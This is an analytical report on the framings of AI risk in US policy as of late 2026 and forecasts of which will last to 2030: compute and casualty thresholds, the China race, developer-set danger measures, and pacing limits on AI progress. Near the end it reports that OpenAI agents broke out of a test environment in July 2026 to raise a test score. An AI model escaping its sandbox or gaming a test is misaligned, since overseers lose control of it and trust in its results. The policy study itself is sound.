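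The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks and weapons, but it would also assess foreign systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

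This put the race frame into an institution's remit, and legislators have since tried to make it permanent. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a proposal to establish CAISI in law and have its director oversee assessments of American and competitors' systems.

The Trump administration then began describing AI as dangerous again. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed concerns about AI's dangers and tried to override state safety laws. If Bullock is right, a demonstration of what a model could do changed their minds when three years of warnings had not, although the warnings may have affected how they interpreted the demonstration.

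One result was the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a White House task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, which suggests the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security problem. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates.

In December the AI companies agreed on deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

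The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. IT之家 reports that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor were also not fully defined. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the scope of the audit was settled. Even so, the White House had asked for outside auditors a year before Illinois would legally require audits.

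### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress in December 2026, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
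|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two others |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Official approval before release | Government safety standards and developer liability |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

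The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the terms of debate changed. The July version had bipartisan support, including from the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, Trahan had removed the override of stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, had a Republican backer.

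It was also the first to address how fast AI improves. CAISI could require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight and to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing new models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would thus have more power over loss of control than its predecessor had, even though the word "safety" had been removed from the agency's name eighteen months earlier.

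The draft's remedies resemble those in the July letter by AI company employees and in Dario Amodei's November essay, but the similarity alone can't show where the sponsors got them.

Officials would also have to choose what to limit. If they froze the computing used for training but efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers could still do with the same computing what would have taken six times as much a year earlier. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but officials would need tests that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

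The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, at the same rate of improvement, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the bill passed would need about 7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

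## Which AI framing choices are likely to last, and with what consequences

By December 2026, at least six ways of framing AI's dangers were influencing laws, bills or official policy. In genetic engineering and nanotechnology, frames seemed to last longer when they were written into a statute that others copied, an organised group depended on them, no administrative body could revise them alone, and new evidence could not change what they covered. Only two of the four historical cases clearly fitted this pattern, so any percentage in a forecast about AI is a rough judgement.

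| Framing choice | In a statute or copied definition | Organised group depends on it | No administrative body can revise it alone | Evidence can't change what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger defined by training compute | Yes | Partly: it exempts small developers | Yes in American states, no in the EU | Yes in the states; EU officials can add models |
| Catastrophe defined by deaths and money | Yes | Not clearly | Yes | Yes |
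| AI as a race | Not yet: one agency's remit and pending bills | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Developers define and measure the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes in the states | No, but developers control much of the evidence |
| Safety kept apart from present harms | Partly: separate laws | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Human control or pace as the central demand | Not yet, except as one danger among several | Not clearly | No binding rule to revise yet | No |

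### Training compute

Compute thresholds will probably stay in the law after they stop identifying the most dangerous models. There is about an 80% chance that California or New York will still use a training-compute threshold in 2030, but only about a 25% chance that either will rely on compute alone to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate.

Even early supporters knew the threshold was crude. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of it may be harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous. The proxy has since become worse. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to account for 90–99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation,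 which trains one model on another's outputs. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to teach a smaller model that needs only 10^25, most of California's duties would apply only to the first model, even if the second could do nearly everything the first could.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028. Anthropic used the same threshold in a draft federal bill in October 2026. David Sacks objected that it would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anyone who tries to lower California's threshold will probably meet the same objection.

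If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, small companies and those that train efficiently will gain, because the law will cover fewer of their models. People harmed by a very capable model trained with little compute will lose out. International agreements could suffer too. backslashN points out that many proposals for slowing AI depend on monitoring large computer clusters, which won't work if developers can build dangerous models on smaller ones.

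The first forecast would be wrong if both states dropped the number by 2030, for example by replacing it with tests of what a model can do.

### Deaths and dollars

The figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion look even more likely to last. They have about an 85% chance of still being in at least one American law in 2030, because legislators keep copying them and no official can change them.

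Anthropic's draft bill also copied California's thresholds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. The draft would have kept these thresholds but overridden California's law on frontier models.

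Thresholds like these give officials a clear rule, but one that applies to developers only when the potential harm is very large. The word "imminent" would narrow it further. A model with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100, twice the threshold, but a judge might well decide that such an unlikely disaster was not imminent. The rule also leaves out people who suffer smaller harms, however many of them there are, and it prevents others from learning from near misses that companies don't have to report.

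An accident that killed 20 people would probably do more than any argument to change these figures, because people would then see a threshold of 50 deaths as callous. The forecast will be wrong if no American law in force in 2030 defines an AI catastrophe by these figures.

### The race with China

There is about a 75% chance that in 2030 the American government will still describe staying ahead of China as a main aim of its AI policy, although no statute defines AI as a race and a president could abandon that framing in one speech.

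One reason is that almost any evidence seems to support the race frame. If Chinese models are behind, the United States has a lead to protect, and if they catch up, it has to hurry. Talk of a race can also help to create one, just as the bank in Jedlička's example fails because customers wrongly expect it to and withdraw their money.

The frame helps companies that want lighter rules and defence agencies that want larger budgets. It is less useful to chipmakers, who lose Chinese customers to export controls. If haste causes an accident, people in both countries lose, whichever country is ahead. Harms from a country's own military systems would probably be the least governed, because officials have reasons to keep those systems secret and are reluctant to restrict them when a rival is making progress.

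Safety rules are possible even if the framing of AI as a race between the United States and China lasts. By late 2026 the White House was asking companies to hire safety auditors while a federal agency compared American models with Chinese ones. But a treaty in force by 2030 that limited AI development in both countries and let each check the other's compliance would be strong evidence that the race was no longer the main frame.

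### Developers' own measurements

Companies mostly decide for themselves which abilities would make a model too dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer names such an ability in advance, for example helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Testers can then ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the developer decides whether that is too much.

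Developers know their models best, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also control what outsiders can publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions.

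Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes what the public should measure: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These numbers would be useful for understanding what happens inside a company, but they don't cover how its products affect people outside it.

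The draft bill would have protected this arrangement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that outside evaluators could have certified themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or for safe models. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could have paid their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than a rival bill on company security, and that it dealt with escapes and automated AI research.

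Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill on 16 October. Within days, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it would rewrite part of the text. Developers can therefore propose definitions, but they can't count on Congress passing them unchanged.

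There is about a 65% chance that the largest American developers will still set their own danger thresholds in 2030, though outsiders will probably do more of the testing. Experience with environmental law suggests that outside testing may not be enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that environmental impact assessments have rarely guided decisions as intended, and have often become paperwork or drifted towards easier questions.

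Large developers and the audit firms they hire would gain from this outcome. The public would lose some protection, especially against dangers no company had thought of and dangers a company's profits depended on, such as a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking. The forecast would look wrong if regulators set binding danger thresholds and used them to block a model that its developer considered safe.

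### Safety and present harms

American and British officials will probably (about 60% likely) still treat AI safety and present harms such as discrimination as separate subjects in 2030. The separation has less legal protection than the figures for deaths and money, but many laws, budgets and careers already follow it.

Even groups that care about both child safety and the risks of the most capable models tend to keep the two subjects apart. In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in signing a letter to the Senate. The broad coalition's minimum demands were mainly about the most capable models. It mentioned further rules to protect children from chatbots only among "other important measures".

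Treating discrimination and safety as separate problems has benefits for both. Legislators can pass a law on hiring software without first agreeing about superintelligence, and an institute that tests whether models deceive people can hire specialists in deception. But researchers on discrimination lose out when "safety" attracts most of the money and attention. Harms that fit neither category are the most likely to go ungoverned. For example, if hospitals used a very capable model that gave slightly worse advice about poor patients, a law on hiring software wouldn't apply, and the harm would involve neither a loss of control nor a single incident that kills 50 people.

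If one regulator gained power over both kinds of harm under a single definition of risk, that would show the separation between them had ended. The EU's definition of systemic risk is already broad enough to allow this, so the forecast covers only the United States and Britain.

### Human control and the pace of progress

Nearly everyone in the debate now supports human control. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The phrase will probably remain popular because it commits its users to very little, which also allows rivals to use it.

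A limit on the pace of progress would commit them to much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among Amodei's principles for legislation a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under Jakub Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes, companies would stop at each agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, and somebody would have to define both the limit and the milestone.

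Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt a similar definition. They want to restrict the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research and some products. A company would have an obvious reason to call a more capable coding assistant a mere product, so Westover and Sheffield would rather wrongly restrict some harmless work than let real capability research through.

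Legislators quickly took up the idea of pacing AI development. AI company employees published their letter in late July, and on 19 November three representatives announced plans for a bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December, the draft bill allowed limits on the growth of capabilities. But legislators can easily change or abandon a draft. There is about a 35% chance that a binding American limit on the pace of AI development will be in force in 2030.

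Such a limit would give safety researchers more time. Leading companies might also gain if it stopped their rivals from catching up. Smaller developers would lose, as would patients waiting for treatments that faster AI progress might produce. Neither human control nor a slower pace would prevent discrimination by a well-supervised system. A government could also keep AI under human control while using it to watch its citizens. The forecast would be wrong if, by 2030, officials had used a legal power to delay a company's training because its models were improving too fast.

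### Grey goo and extinction warnings

Some people worry that extinction warnings could stigmatize research on loss of control, as fears of grey goo may have stigmatized molecular manufacturing. As the frightening image spread, respectable scientists would avoid the research, and funders would follow them. The lack of experiments would then seem to confirm critics' claims that the research had no substance.

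This could happen, but the comparison with Drexler is flawed. He was seeking support for a technology that nobody had built, so an image that made it look absurd or frightening threatened the whole project. AI companies earn billions of dollars despite warnings of extinction, so if those warnings discredit anything, it will be the research on preventing a disaster.

That research is also much better protected than Drexler's was. The British institute's £15 million alignment programme alone is larger than the yearly funding that Richard Jones thought molecular manufacturing needed and never got, and the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Chemists could point out in 2003 that nobody had made an assembler, but critics can no longer call loss of control purely imaginary, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Those agents escaped to improve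 a test score, which is far less serious than killing everyone, so the incident is a much stronger argument for research on control than for predictions of extinction.

Established scientists would also find it harder to exclude the people warning about AI, because some of the field's best-known researchers signed the warnings, as did the heads of leading companies. Muehlhauser cites one cryonicist's account of such an exclusion, in which biologists who studied freezing changed their society's rules to keep cryonics supporters out.

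A narrower version of the grey goo story is more plausible. Officials embarrassed by talk of extinction might keep funding tests of cyberattacks but drop research on whether models hide their aims, much as Congress replaced the study of molecular manufacturing with a safer one in 2003. The American institute moved somewhat in this direction in 2025, when the word "safety" was removed from its name. There is about a 10% chance that by 2030 officials will have cut most public funding for research on loss of control because they consider the warnings discredited.

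Dependence on AI companies probably threatens research on loss of control more than ridicule does. Drexler's supporters had too little money, but they could publish whatever they calculated. Loss-of-control researchers often need a company's permission to examine its best models and, as METR found, to publish what they see.

### Reasons to doubt these forecasts

AI may change too fast for any law to matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its capabilities index almost doubled in speed in April 2024. Congress has been much slower. Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had proposals for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a safety law, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill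 on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of them.

AI changes faster than the law, which is a good reason to expect laws to become irrelevant, but not to expect legislators to replace them. A threshold can stay in force for years after it stops covering the models that matter. The forecasts about which rules will last therefore deserve more confidence than the claims about who will gain or lose from them.

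Competition between frames also makes it unlikely that one will win everywhere. The race frame could continue to guide a federal agency, for example, while state laws measure harm by the number of deaths. Jedlička argues that organised opposition could change AI's course, but the forecasts leave out most of the ways this could happen.

A major incident could upset all six forecasts. The escapes of July 2026 changed the debate within weeks, and a disaster with many deaths would change it more. People would still have to decide what kind of disaster it was. Mad cow disease probably reduced support for GM food in Europe, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. If AI agents shut down a power grid, some people would blame a careless company, others a foreign government, and others the decision to build such agents at all. People would be more likely to accept explanations they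 already know, but nobody can predict which incident will come first or which explanation will fit it best.

Commercial and military interests may shape AI policy more than any framing does. Jedlička describes an alliance of technology companies, financiers and government agencies in the United States, and large state spending in China, partly for military purposes. If these interests decide policy, the race frame will last because powerful people find it useful, and persuading them to use other words would achieve little. This is a strong objection to treating the frame as the cause of policy. It is a weaker objection to the forecast that the frame will last, because that forecast already relied partly on the frame having an organised group's support.

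The early period for AI may also be over. In public debate it probably ended by 2023, when several frames were already well known, so it is late to introduce a new fear of AI to the public. But Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so there is still time to affect the first federal definition, which could influence later ones as California's influenced New York's.

### Making early rules easier to correct

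Governments have often regulated a technology late without disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car pollution. Late rules worked in that case because the damage built up slowly enough for governments to limit or repair it. Some AI accidents might be irreversible, so legislators have good reason to act before they know enough and should expect to get some definitions wrong.

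Adjustable thresholds are the most obvious precaution. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold, and its Joint Research Centre has studied how to adjust a compute threshold and check whether a model exceeds it. A threshold could also move automatically if a state regulated every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. If the largest had used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If a later model used 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be regulated, even though it was no safer than before. This method would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it works better for dangers that come from being ahead than for dangers like help with weapons, which don't diminish when a rival builds a larger model.

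Letting officials change the number avoids this problem but creates others. Companies can't plan as easily, and lobbyists need to persuade only one agency to weaken the rule. Officials can also lose in court, as the US Department of Agriculture did when it tried to update its rules for GM crops.

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies adapt to fixed categories, for example by splitting or rebranding a product so that it falls outside them. Paz recommends that governments treat each rule as an experiment, monitoring and revising it. This is sensible, but officials would need enough staff and data to notice when companies have adapted. Companies could also profit from each loophole until the next revision.

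If a law's definition of catastrophe expired after three years, its supporters would have to defend 50 deaths as the right threshold or choose a better one. However, an opponent of regulation would only have to prevent a vote, which is easy in a Congress that rarely holds one. A safer design would keep developers' duties in force and let only the definition expire, with an agency choosing a temporary replacement if legislators did nothing. Developers would then have little reason to delay a vote, but the agency might end up making most of the decisions.

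Broader participation could draw attention to harms that developers and safety researchers overlook. Its main drawback is delay. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took more than seven months to go from its first hearing on recombinant DNA to an ordinance, and the city halted the riskier experiments for much of that time. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a sixth each year, it falls by about two-thirds in seven months. A citizens' panel on AI would therefore need either a similar halt, which companies would resist, or a question that didn't depend on the latest models, such as which decisions humans should always make.

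Governments and donors could also pay outsiders to become experts, as Muehlhauser describes happening in American medicine. The doctors' main professional body had long avoided authoritative statements about ethics, and from the 1960s theologians and philosophers studied the subject full-time. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these newcomers were the recognised experts. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders played a major part in the change.

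AI developers have not left a similar gap, because they already publish their own definitions of danger. Outsiders would need enough money and access to compete with them. If outsiders succeeded, their definitions could become locked in too. Many doctors resented the newcomers for their lack of medical training, and Muehlhauser finds that the early laws and court decisions those newcomers influenced still have an outsized effect.
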